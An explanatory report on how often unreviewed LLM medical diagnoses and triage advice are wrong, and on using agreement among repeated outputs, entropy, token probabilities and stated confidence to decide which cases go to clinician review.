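# Reliability of unreviewed LLM medical predictions and the case for manual review of low-agreement outputs

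## What is an unreviewed LLM prediction, and what is a low-agreement output?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program, trained on large amounts of text, that writes text in reply to a prompt. Hospitals, companies and patients use LLMs to suggest diagnoses, judge how urgent a case is, read medical records and recommend actions such as renewing a prescription. An *unreviewed prediction* is a medical output that a person or another program acts on before a clinician checks it.

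Clinicians cannot check everything, and LLMs are often used to save them time. One proposed safeguard is to collect several answers to the same case and see whether they match. *Agreement* is the share of answers that match the most common one. A *low-agreement output* is one whose agreement falls below a threshold the operator chose in advance. Under this proposal, low-agreement cases go to a clinician, a step researchers call *deferral*, and the remaining answers go out without review.

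### How a model produces an answer, and why the answer changes

An LLM writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software converts these scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process using the longer text. This random draw is why the same model with the same prompt and settings can give different diagnoses for one patient, according to Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025) in *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility*.

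A setting called the temperature, T, controls how randomly the model picks each token. The probability of a token is proportional to e^(score/T). If two candidate tokens have scores of 2 and 1, the model picks the first 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. Each token depends on the ones before it, so one unlikely pick near the start can lead to a different diagnosis.

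The same prompt often gets different answers even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the highest-scoring token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains that a server handles many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The order matters because computers round as they add. For example, a computer can evaluate (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 as 0 but 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) as 0.1. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) saw the effect on their own hardware in *Same Patient, Different Order*. At temperature 0, twenty identical calls always returned the same text when the server handled one request at a time, but four of twelve test settings returned more than one version when the server had other traffic.

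How much an LLM's answers vary when a query is repeated depends heavily on the model and the cases. A systematic review, *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, reports that only 32% of ChatGPT's responses were fully consistent when researchers repeated identical queries about 362 breast cancer patients. In a set of head and neck cancer cases, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was consistent every time. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

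A model's own probabilities are simpler to obtain than repeated runs, but they are probabilities of tokens, and a clinician needs the probability of a disease. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Position Paper On Diagnostic Uncertainty Estimation from Large Language Models*, note that a 20% chance of pneumonia and a 90% chance require very different responses. They gave two open models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-70B, the records of 660 hospital patients and asked whether each had sepsis, an arrhythmia or heart failure. The probabilities they derived from the "yes" and "no" tokens all fell between 0.323 and 0.337, although 43% of the patients had sepsis and only 11% had heart failure.

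### Four tasks, and what counts as the same answer

Agreement requires a decision about when two answers match, and that decision differs by task.

In diagnosis, the output is the name of a disease, or a letter on a multiple-choice exam. Letters are easy to compare, which is one reason so many agreement studies use exam questions. Free-text diagnoses are harder to compare. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) compared ten frontier models on real inpatient cases and used a jury of other LLMs to score the diagnoses. All the jury models ranked GPT-5.1 first and the ward's own diagnoses last.

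Triage sorts patients by urgency into a few ordered levels, so outputs are easy to match. The direction of an error matters, though, because judging a case less urgent than it is (*under-triage*) can delay care the patient needs at once. *ALLMTS* (2026), which describes an automated triage system, includes ten runs of four methods on 50 scenarios. An LLM with web search changed its prediction between runs on 13 of the 50.

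Extraction means filling in fields from a written record, and the right answer is usually somewhere in the text. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) found that models came close to the agreement between two human readers on well-defined items such as tumour size. But on whether a melanoma report revised an earlier one, the agreement score was 0.30 for the model and 0.59 between humans. *Automated identification of radiotherapy treatment sites from unstructured physician notes* shows a similar pattern. The model reached 96.1% accuracy, and the cases where it and two human observers disagreed were ones where the notes needed interpretation.

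The fourth task is recommending an action, where outputs can disagree in the most ways. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran 50 tasks from a simulated hospital record system five times each, with identical inputs. With Llama-3.1-8B at temperature 0.7, 43 tasks produced at least one order, and in all 43 the orders differed between runs. In 26 of them, the order was present in some runs and missing in others. In 28, the runs differed on a medical code, a recorded value, a drug or a dose. That count would have been 33 if the researchers had treated "Orthopaedic surgical referral" and "Orthopedic surgery referral", which have the same code, as different orders. They tested only two small, compressed models, and they claim only that such divergence exists, not that stronger models would diverge at the same rate.

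### Who checks, and when

People can act on LLM outputs after a clinician checks all of them, after a clinician checks selected ones, or without any check.

Systems that can place orders are usually designed so that a clinician checks everything they produce. The survey *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (2025) describes agents that draft orders and referrals, which wait in a queue until a clinician signs them off. It also warns that busy workflows make it hard to keep up critical review at every step. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) reserves its highest level of autonomy for systems that carry out whole clinical workflows and involve a human only for exceptions. It finds that no current system fully reaches that level.

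A prescription programme in Utah is meant to reduce physician review in stages. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets Doctronic use an AI system to renew existing prescriptions. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians review every renewal afterwards. After that, they review 5–10% of renewals each month. Renewals in the second phase count as unreviewed predictions here, because the patient may already be taking the drug when a physician reviews the decision.

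Doctronic's system must also pass a case to a physician when it is too complex, when information conflicts or when the patient's condition suggests a complication. Low agreement among repeated answers is not a listed trigger. The programme was still in its first phase in April 2026, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026). *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026), an Associated Press report, said that by July the company expected to move soon to fully automated refills.

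The Utah Department of Commerce says a second Utah pilot, for psychiatric drugs, requires an "agreement rate" above 98% in its first phase. This rate measures agreement between the software and a physician. Agreement among a model's own answers is a separate measure, and one can be high without the other being high.

### Where the several answers come from

The most common way to get outputs to compare is *repeated sampling*, in which the operator asks one model the same question several times with randomness switched on. *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (2026) traces the method to work by Wang and colleagues on "self-consistency", which sampled several chains of reasoning and kept the most frequent answer to raise accuracy. Researchers later used such samples to measure stability. The method can still be useful at low temperatures, since the wording of the medical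 answers in the 2026 study varied substantially even at 0.2.

An operator can also vary the prompt. Shyr and colleagues used five prompts that called for different styles of diagnostic reasoning, including Bayesian reasoning, which starts from a prior probability and updates it. In *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*, Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues (2026) gave three copies of one model different specialist roles.

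The last option is to ask different models. Nguyen and colleagues tried this too, on 2,000 Vietnamese exam questions. Three copies of Qwen3-32B in different roles were unanimous on 72.3% of the questions. When Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B filled the roles instead, they were unanimous on 39.6%. If every split vote were deferred to clinicians, they would review about 28% of the cases with the first panel and 60% with the second.

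### One case, five runs

Suppose a patient has sudden chest pain and shortness of breath, and the operator runs the same model five times on the same notes. Four runs give pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in an artery of the lung, and one gives pneumonia. The most common answer came from four of the five runs, so agreement is 0.8.

If the rule sends a clinician only cases with agreement below 0.8, this answer goes out without review. If this patient has pneumonia, the released diagnosis is wrong, even though one of the five runs was correct. A rule that requires unanimity would send the case to the clinician. Five runs can only produce an agreement of 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 or 0.2, so a threshold of 0.9 has the same effect as a threshold of 1.0. The score doesn't depend on the content of the answers, so a 4–1 split between two diseases with different treatments scores 0.8, as does a 4–1 split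 between two forms of the same disease.

When four of five runs give the same answer, the agreement score is 0.8, but the answer may have less than an 80% chance of being right. *Prompt Engineering in Clinical Practice*, a tutorial for clinicians, gives an example in which four of five runs rate a heart failure patient as high risk. It treats this agreement as a reason for more confidence, but also tells readers to verify the result. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026), seven models each assessed ten scientific articles five times against a list of reporting criteria. The majority answer matched the human reviewers 65.0% of the time when the runs split 4–1, and 55.2% when they split 3–2. Although these were research articles rather than patient records, and the reviewers often disagreed with each other, a single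 differing run was still a clear sign that the majority answer might be wrong.

### The same answer again is not the right answer

*Repeatability* is how close results are to each other under the same conditions. In draft guidance that Shyr and colleagues follow, the US Food and Drug Administration distinguishes it from *reproducibility*, which is how close results are under different conditions that the tester specified beforehand, such as other prompts. A stuck thermometer that always shows 37 degrees has perfect repeatability, but its readings are usually wrong.

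Shyr and colleagues ran three models 100 times per prompt on 518 exam cases and 90 rare-disease cases. They could compare repeatability with accuracy only for ChatGPT-4 on the exam cases. For four of the five prompts, all but the one for intuitive reasoning, repeatability did not differ significantly between the cases the model got right and those it got wrong. However, they scored repeatability by the similarity of the full texts and the spread of the token probabilities, not by whether the final answers matched. Low agreement between final answers could therefore still indicate an error when these scores do not.

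*The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) asked small models each question in MedQA, a set drawn from the US medical licensing exam, ten times and counted their final answers. At temperature 0.3, Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B was consistently right on 66% of questions and consistently wrong on 23%. At 0.7, those shares fell to 47% and 13%. The added randomness reduced consistent errors by 10 percentage points, but it also reduced consistent correct answers by 19.

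Answers that stay consistent when the prompt is reworded can still be wrong. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026), Gemma 2 was the most consistent model across rewordings and also the least accurate, at 33.0–43.5%. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) reports that when all eight candidate answers to a MedQA question matched, the shared answer was wrong 13.4% of the time. On MedMCQA, another set of medical exam questions, the error rate was 22.3%.

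### Measuring a review rule on ten cases

Four measures describe how well a rule works. Take ten invented cases with five runs each, where the most common answer is right in seven and wrong in three:

| Agreement | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 1 |

*Coverage* is the share of cases whose answers go out without review, and *selective risk* is the error rate among those answers. With no review, coverage is 100% and selective risk is 30%. If a clinician reviews every case with agreement below 0.8, coverage is 80% and two of the eight released answers are wrong, a selective risk of 25%. If the clinician reviews every case without unanimous agreement, coverage drops to 50% and selective risk to 20%. The one remaining error is in a unanimous answer, so no agreement threshold would send it to review.

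*AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a signal ranks cases, regardless of threshold. Here it is the chance that a random wrong answer has lower agreement than a random right one, with ties counted as half. Three wrong and seven right answers make 21 pairs. The wrong answer has lower agreement in 11 pairs, equal agreement in 6, and higher agreement in 4, so the AUROC is (11 + 3)/21, or 0.67. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

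*Calibration* is how closely predicted probabilities match the share of answers that are right. Average agreement across the ten cases is 0.84, but only 70% of the answers are right, so anyone who read agreement as a probability would be overconfident. Subtracting 0.14 from every value would correct the average without changing the order of the cases, so the AUROC would stay the same. A review rule depends mainly on good ranking, but calibration also matters when someone reads agreement as a probability.

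### The proposal under test

The proposal is to release high-agreement outputs and send the rest to a clinician. Nguyen and colleagues tested it on 1,272 MedQA questions. Three copies of Qwen3-32B answered separately in specialist roles, and the researchers ranked the system's final answers by how much those first answers agreed. The error rate was 16.7% across all final answers and 10.2% among the 80% with the highest agreement.

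Without review, that means 167 errors per 1,000 questions. Under the rule, 800 answers go out unreviewed with about 82 errors, roughly half the total, and a clinician reviews the 200 cases that contain the other 85. The clinician would find an error in roughly two of every five cases, compared with one in six if the cases were chosen at random. Whether the rule is worth using depends on how much harm the 82 unreviewed errors can do and whether the clinician corrects the other 85.

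## How often are LLM diagnoses and triage decisions wrong when nobody checks them?

Error rates in medical LLM studies from 2026 vary from about 3% to more than 80%, mainly because researchers set different tasks and defined errors differently. Triage offers the most direct evidence about unreviewed predictions, because companies already give triage advice to the public and patients can act on it before speaking to a clinician.

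### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health feature within its chatbot, on 7 January 2026. It is meant partly to suggest how soon a user should see a clinician. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it on 9–11 January, when it ran on GPT-5-mini.

Clinicians wrote 30 scenarios from 21 clinical domains. Each scenario had one version with only symptoms and history, and another that added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers ran each of the resulting 60 vignettes (short written cases) under 16 conditions by varying the patient's race and sex, whether someone had falsely reassured or alarmed the patient, and whether a problem such as lack of insurance made care hard to reach. This produced 960 responses.

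Three physicians independently decided how urgent each vignette was, using clinical guidelines. They gave 30 vignettes a single right level and accepted two adjacent levels for the other 30. These are the results for the 480 responses to vignettes with a single right level:

| Right level | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
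| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

ChatGPT Health under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 responses (52%), each time advising the patient to see a doctor within 24–48 hours. It over-triaged non-urgent cases in 83 of 128 responses, mostly by recommending a routine appointment for something the patient could watch at home, and it sent none of these patients to the emergency department. The researchers suggest that very mild and very severe cases may be scarce in the training data.

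When the physicians had accepted two triage levels, 96% of responses fell within the accepted range, but 61% chose the less urgent of the two. In these borderline vignettes, false reassurance or alarm from friends or family raised the share of responses that changed level from 3.3% to 13.3%. Race, sex and barriers to care had no significant effect, though the sample was too small to rule out important differences.

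### Advice to wait after naming the danger

Some of the under-triaged responses described the warning sign and still advised the patient to wait. In one vignette, a 36-year-old with asthma had wheezed for 12 hours and used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. ChatGPT Health described the patient's slightly raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor ventilation, but noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences and recommended a doctor's visit within 24–48 hours. It made that recommendation in 13 of 16 responses, and in 15 of 16 when the vignette contained only symptoms and history.

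The other emergency was diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin lets acids build up in the blood. ChatGPT Health under-triaged a 23-year-old with this condition in 5 of 16 responses when the vignette included test results, and in none of 16 when it didn't. The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* includes responses that correctly identified early or mild ketoacidosis in this patient, but called some of the other test results reassuring and advised waiting. Ramaswamy and colleagues regard even mild ketoacidosis as an emergency by definition.

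Normal test results also coincided with a missing safety message. In one vignette, a patient reported suicidal thoughts and had considered a method. ChatGPT Health displayed a banner linking to a crisis line in all 16 responses when the vignette had no test results, and in none of the 16 responses when it included normal results. The researchers tested 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts, and the banner appeared at least once in only four of them.

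### Objections to the 52% figure

The 64 emergency responses came from four vignettes about two medical conditions, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In the *Peer Review File* (2026), one of the journal's reviewers also objected that the 16 experimental conditions had little effect on the answers, so the figure of 960 responses overstated how many different cases the researchers had tested.

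During peer review, the researchers added four textbook emergencies: stroke, meningitis, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction) and aortic dissection (a tear in the body's main artery). ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. Adding these to the original 64 responses would bring the under-triage rate down to 33 of 192, or 17%. However, OpenAI may have changed the model before this extra test, which took place on 27 January. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, a small test from November 2025, also used well-known emergencies such as stroke and sepsis, and ChatGPT and Gemini sent all five emergency cases to the emergency department. An overall error rate for emergencies therefore depends heavily on how many are obvious.

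Other critics focus on the answer format. Ramaswamy and colleagues told the model to use only the information in the message and to choose one of four letters, even if it would normally ask a question first. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested the same 60 vignettes on six other models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers did not have access to ChatGPT Health. On the four emergency vignettes, the six models under-triaged 17% of the time with the original prompt. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer freely, the rate was 50%. When the models had to answer the same rewritten cases with a letter, it was 21%.

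In every free-text error, the model advised seeing a doctor soon, usually the same day, and two LLM judges scored this as "within 24–48 hours". Much of this advice was conditional. In the ketoacidosis case without test results, the models told the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check. A physician who reviewed a sample of the responses rated two from the disputed emergency cases as appropriate and safe, and disagreed that the asthma patient needed to go to the emergency department at once. If this physician is right about the asthma case, most of the errors in the original emergency figure disappear, but the three physicians in the original study had reached the opposite view based on asthma guidelines.

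This criticism makes 52% a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in ordinary use. But it does not show that the original advice was safe, because ChatGPT Health recommended waiting a day or two when the emergency department was also an option.

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower also disputed the design, telling Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026), the company said it had built the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of users had access while it worked on safety. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that their vignettes were clearer and more complete than what real users type, so performance in real use is unlikely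 to be better, but they had no data from real conversations to test this.

### Results from later models

Medical Economics reported that the ChatGPT Health researchers plan to test updated versions. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) gives results for a newer model, GPT-5.5 Instant. Physicians reviewed 3,500 responses in all, comparing those from several models with answers that other physicians had written without AI. They found that GPT-5.5 Instant missed fewer warning signs and necessary referrals than the older models or the physicians did. OpenAI ran this evaluation itself, on different cases from those in the ChatGPT Health study.

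An independent test in July 2026 used 150 questions about breathing problems, two-thirds of them from public patient enquiries. Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, sent each question twice to three chatbots and let them answer freely. Respiratory physicians scored the responses without knowing which model had written them. The error rates come from the first round:

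| Outcome | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinically acceptable | 88.0% | 81.3% | 74.0% |
| Major safety error | 3.3% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Under-triage, all 150 questions | 4.7% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Under-triage, 50 high-risk questions | 8.0% | 16.0% | 22.0% |
| Consistent advice in both rounds | 94.0% | 89.3% | 84.7% |

All 50 high-risk questions described patients who needed emergency care immediately. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged four of them (8%). This is far below 52%, but the two studies used different cases and scoring, and four errors are too few for a precise estimate. Xiao and colleagues chose equal numbers of low-, moderate- and high-risk questions, so the overall rates would change with the mix of questions that real patients send.

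### Early differential diagnosis

A differential diagnosis is a list of diseases that could explain what a clinician knows so far. Marc Succi and colleagues at the US hospital system Mass General Brigham tested whether LLMs could produce one and published the results in *JAMA Network Open* in April 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports that the team ran 21 general-purpose models on 29 standard cases during 2025, revealing each case in stages. Medical students scored the answers against the MSD Manual, a medical reference work.

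Mass General Brigham reported that every model reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when given all the relevant information. On the early differential, the list of possible diagnoses, every model failed more than 80% of the questions. 2 Minute Medicine explains that the researchers counted any answer that was not fully correct as a failure, so a list that included the patient's actual disease could still fail for leaving out another plausible one.

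The 80% figure is not the share of patients who would receive a wrong diagnosis. An incomplete list can still cause harm, because a person who relies on it may never test for the missing disease. Succi concluded that off-the-shelf models were not ready for unsupervised clinical use.

### The strongest results

Microsoft's MAI-DxO is an AI system that works through a case by asking questions and ordering tests. In a study published in *Science* in October 2026, Microsoft compared it with generalist physicians on simulated cases. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, against 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it was right 80% of the time, against 47% for the physicians.

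Brodeur and colleagues, also in *Science* in 2026, tested an OpenAI reasoning model on written cases and on the records of real patients from a Boston emergency department. Using only the information available at triage, the model named the right diagnosis or a very close one for about two-thirds of the patients. Two physicians did so for about half.

Despite these strong results, an operator who released every MAI-DxO answer without review would still release a wrong diagnosis in about one in six cases on the hard set and one in five on the typical set. The comparison with physicians also complicates the argument for review, because a physician who is right less often than the system when working alone may replace correct answers as well as wrong ones.

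### Why the results differ

Much of the gap comes from the information each model had. MAI-DxO could ask for missing findings, while Ramaswamy and colleagues told ChatGPT Health to answer without asking questions. The models Succi and colleagues tested did well once they had the whole case. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues used the original prompt, the six models chose an accepted triage level for 86.7% of vignettes with test results or other measurements and 76.9% of those with only symptoms and history.

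Under-triage rates also differ between models. In the July respiratory test, Grok 4.1 under-triaged high-risk questions almost three times as often as ChatGPT-5.5. On the asthma vignette with test results, ChatGPT Health under-triaged the case in 13 of 16 responses. The six models in the later test were given the standard version of that vignette with the same prompt, and they chose the emergency department in all 12 responses.

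The answer format can change a result even when the case and the model stay the same. In a separate experiment, Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested five models on another asthma emergency, running each model 25 times with the answer restricted to a letter and 25 times with free text. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 responses with a letter and in all 25 with free text. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended it in none of the letter responses and all 25 free-text responses. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats. Requiring a letter made the GPT and Gemini models look worse in this experiment, but it improved the six models' combined score on the rewritten vignettes from the original study, so neither format is reliably harder.

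Finally, most of these studies used written cases, and nobody received care based on the answers. Brodeur and colleagues used real records, but the patients had already received care. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite controlled studies in which real users left out symptoms and misapplied correct advice. A chatbot can therefore do well on a complete vignette and still leave a patient with the wrong plan. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji argues that the decisive test will be real triage, where he thinks human clinicians still have the advantage.

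Reports of harm to real patients are individual accounts, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate. Healthcare Brew mentions one lawsuit that alleges ChatGPT acted as a "suicide coach", but it concerns the general chatbot rather than the triage feature.

### Four kinds of error

Errors in these studies have different causes, and a reviewer would need to do different things to correct them.

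**Missing information.** A model may recommend an action before it has the facts to choose one. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) gives the example of a person who writes only that they feel dizzy. The model should ask questions first, because dizziness with one-sided weakness would be an emergency, while dizziness that follows a skipped meal and passes quickly might need only rest and food. The researchers tested 11 models on 269 points in patient conversations and told them to be brief, safe and action-oriented. When the right step was to ask for more information, only 33.5% of responses asked for it.

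ChatGPT Health's triage of a sore throat also depended on whether the vignette included test results. It over-triaged a 24-year-old with mild symptoms in 13 of 16 responses without the results, but in none of 16 when the vignette included a negative test for strep bacteria and a normal white blood cell count. A clinician reviewing an answer given without these results needs to obtain them, since rereading the message won't supply them.

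Sometimes the model has the facts of a case but applies a false medical rule to them. In the ketoacidosis responses, ChatGPT Health named the condition correctly but recommended care suited to a less dangerous one. Ramaswamy and colleagues think it confused ketoacidosis with high blood sugar alone. Xiao and colleagues found major factual errors in 2.7% of ChatGPT-5.5 responses, 5.3% of Gemini 3.5 Flash responses and 7.3% of Grok 4.1 responses. These errors included inaccurate advice about medication.

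A response can describe the illness accurately but get the urgency wrong, and a reviewer who checks only the diagnosis would miss this error. In the asthma case, ChatGPT Health identified the warning sign but treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as a reason to wait. This kind of error can overlap with wrong knowledge, because a model that gives the wrong timing may also lack a rule about when that illness becomes dangerous.

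**Run-to-run variation.** The same question can get safe advice once and unsafe advice the next time. For 6% of questions in the July test, ChatGPT-5.5's two responses differed in a way that could change what the patient did. For Grok 4.1, the figure was 15%. The two rounds took place up to two weeks apart on public websites, so changes to the models between rounds may explain some of the variation. Xiao and colleagues also counted two responses as consistent when both were unsafe.

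When GPT-5.2 had to choose a letter in the asthma experiment, 21 of its 25 responses were not urgent enough. If all 21 gave the same letter, agreement would be 0.84, and a rule that reviews only cases below 0.8 would release the wrong answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro was asked 25 times and never chose the correct answer, the emergency department. Both models recommended emergency care in every free-text response, so comparing the letter with a free-text answer would have revealed the conflict.

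## Which signals best predict that an answer is wrong?

No signal works best for every model and task. On multiple-choice exams, the probability a model assigns to its chosen letter predicts errors better than the confidence it states. Disagreement among repeated answers is more widely useful because it also works with free text and with models that do not provide token probabilities. In tests on medical tasks, its AUROC has ranged from 0.56, little better than guessing, to 0.79.

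### Vote share and entropy

*Vote share* is another name for agreement. In the chest-pain case, where four of five runs named pulmonary embolism and one named pneumonia, it is 0.8.

Vote share ignores how the remaining answers are spread. *Entropy*, H, takes this into account. If p_i is the share of runs that give answer i, then:

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

Entropy (H) is 0 when every run gives the same answer and rises as the answers spread out. For the chest-pain case, H = −(0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2) = 0.72.

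The highest possible entropy depends on k, the number of answers the model can choose from, and equals log₂ k. Dividing H by this maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives a score that runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (full agreement):

1 − H/log₂ k

Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, used this scaled form for questions with five options, where log₂ 5 is 2.32. If the chest-pain case also had five options, it would score 1 − 0.72/2.32, or 0.69. These are the scores for several ways that five runs can split:

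| Split of five runs | Vote share | Entropy | Scaled entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4–1 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 3–2 | 0.6 | 0.97 | 0.58 |
| 3–1–1 | 0.6 | 1.37 | 0.41 |
| 1–1–1–1–1 | 0.2 | 2.32 | 0 |

The 3–2 and 3–1–1 splits give the top answer the same vote share but have different entropy. Scaling the entropy makes it easier to read, but if all cases have the same number of options, scaling does not change their order, so the AUROC stays the same.

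Both scores measure how likely the model is to repeat an answer, which can differ from how likely the disease is. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a patient known only to have a non-specific symptom such as fever. Flu, a cold and pneumonia are all plausible, so repeated answers should disagree. But common diseases appear far more often than rare ones in medical data, which can make a model repeat one diagnosis more often than the symptoms justify.

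### Grouping free-text answers by meaning

Suppose the five chest-pain runs return "pulmonary embolism", "PE", "pulmonary embolus", "blood clot in the lung" and "pneumonia". A clinician would treat the first four as the same answer, but a program that compares exact wording counts five different answers, which gives a vote share of 0.2 and an entropy of 2.32.

*Semantic entropy* corrects for this by grouping answers with the same meaning before applying the entropy formula. Each p is then the share of answers in one group. Here, one group has four answers and the other has one, so the semantic entropy is 0.72, the same as if the first four runs had used identical words. Some versions weight each answer by its probability instead of counting them equally.

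A language model can group answers by checking whether each of two answers implies, or *entails*, the other. A strict test would put "bacterial pneumonia" and "pneumonia" in separate groups, because the first implies the second but not the reverse. The operator has to decide in advance whether to count them as the same diagnosis, based on whether the treatment would differ.

Simple matching rules can work almost as well as entailment. *Answer Disagreement Detects Unreliable Large Language Model Responses in Medical Question Answering* (Eryılmaz, Bahn and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.686 with fixed rules and 0.692 with entailment on free-text answers. Results for semantic entropy vary between datasets. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), a general comparison of uncertainty methods, reports an AUROC of 0.70 in one test and 0.46, no better than guessing, in another.

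### Token probability

Token probability needs only one run. If a model answers a multiple-choice question with a letter, the signal is the probability of that letter. For example, a model that assigns 0.70 to A, 0.20 to B and 0.10 to the other letters together answers A with a token probability of 0.70. A related signal is the *margin*, the difference in probability between the two most likely tokens, which is 0.50 here.

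When the model writes the answer letter immediately, vote share is an estimate of the token probability. If A has a token probability of 70%, repeated sampling at a temperature of 1 would return A in about 70% of runs, though five runs give only a rough estimate. The two signals diverge when the model writes out its reasoning first, because a paragraph that argues for A makes the letter A almost certain to follow, while another run might produce a paragraph that argues for B.

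Longer answers contain several tokens, and their probabilities can be combined in different ways. For a four-token diagnosis with probabilities of 0.20, 0.95, 0.98 and 0.97, the average is 0.78, the minimum is 0.20 and the product is 0.18. The average is misleadingly high because the last three tokens only complete a medical term that the first one started.

*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* describes a real case in which a model was very uncertain about the first token of a diagnosis, "Ant", but gave the tokens after it very high probabilities. The diagnosis was wrong, yet its average token probability was 0.754. The minimum token probability would have been a better warning, although a low minimum can also come from a harmless choice between two synonyms.

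### Stated confidence and the hybrid score

Stated confidence is the simplest signal to obtain. The operator asks the model for an answer and a confidence score from 0 to 100. If the model writes "pulmonary embolism, 85%", the signal is 0.85. The model generates this number the same way it generates the rest of its text, which does not guarantee that answers marked 85% are right 85% of the time.

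Han and colleagues combined stated confidence with repeated sampling. For each answer, they multiplied the number of runs that gave it by the average confidence stated in those runs, then divided by the total number of runs. The highest result is the *Top Weighted Score*. For example, four of five runs on a chest-pain case might name pulmonary embolism with an average confidence of 85%, and the fifth might name pneumonia at 70%. Pulmonary embolism scores (4 × 85)/5 = 68 and pneumonia scores (1 × 70)/5 = 14, so the Top Weighted Score is 68.

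This hybrid can also change which answer the operator releases. If three of five runs choose A with 60% confidence and two choose B with 95% confidence, B wins by 38 to 36 despite having fewer votes.

### Why good ranking and good calibration come apart

A signal that gives every right answer 0.99 and every wrong answer 0.98 has an AUROC of 1, because it ranks every wrong answer below every right one. But a clinician who read 0.98 as a 98% chance of being right would be badly misled, since every answer with that score is wrong. A model that is right 80% of the time and assigns 80% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores have an AUROC of 0.5, so using them to choose cases for review would be no better than choosing at random.

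Researchers often measure calibration with the *expected calibration error*. They sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight. If ten answers have a confidence of 0.9 and seven are right, the gap is 0.2. If ten more have a confidence of 0.6 and five are right, the gap is 0.1. The expected calibration error for these two bins is 0.15.

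When Gemma-3 classified images of bowel tissue, its confidence signals were moderately useful for choosing which images to review, but not as probabilities. *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (2026) reports AUROCs of about 0.70 for the model's stated confidence and 0.67–0.69 for its token probabilities. Every expected calibration error in the comparison was between 0.46 and 0.64.

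*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o's token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better than its stated confidence did on US medical licensing questions, with AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.70. Their Brier scores were almost tied, at 0.09 for token probability and 0.10 for stated confidence. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. GPT-4o answered 89% of the questions correctly, so high stated confidence on nearly every answer was close to the truth on average, but it did little to identify the 11% that were wrong.

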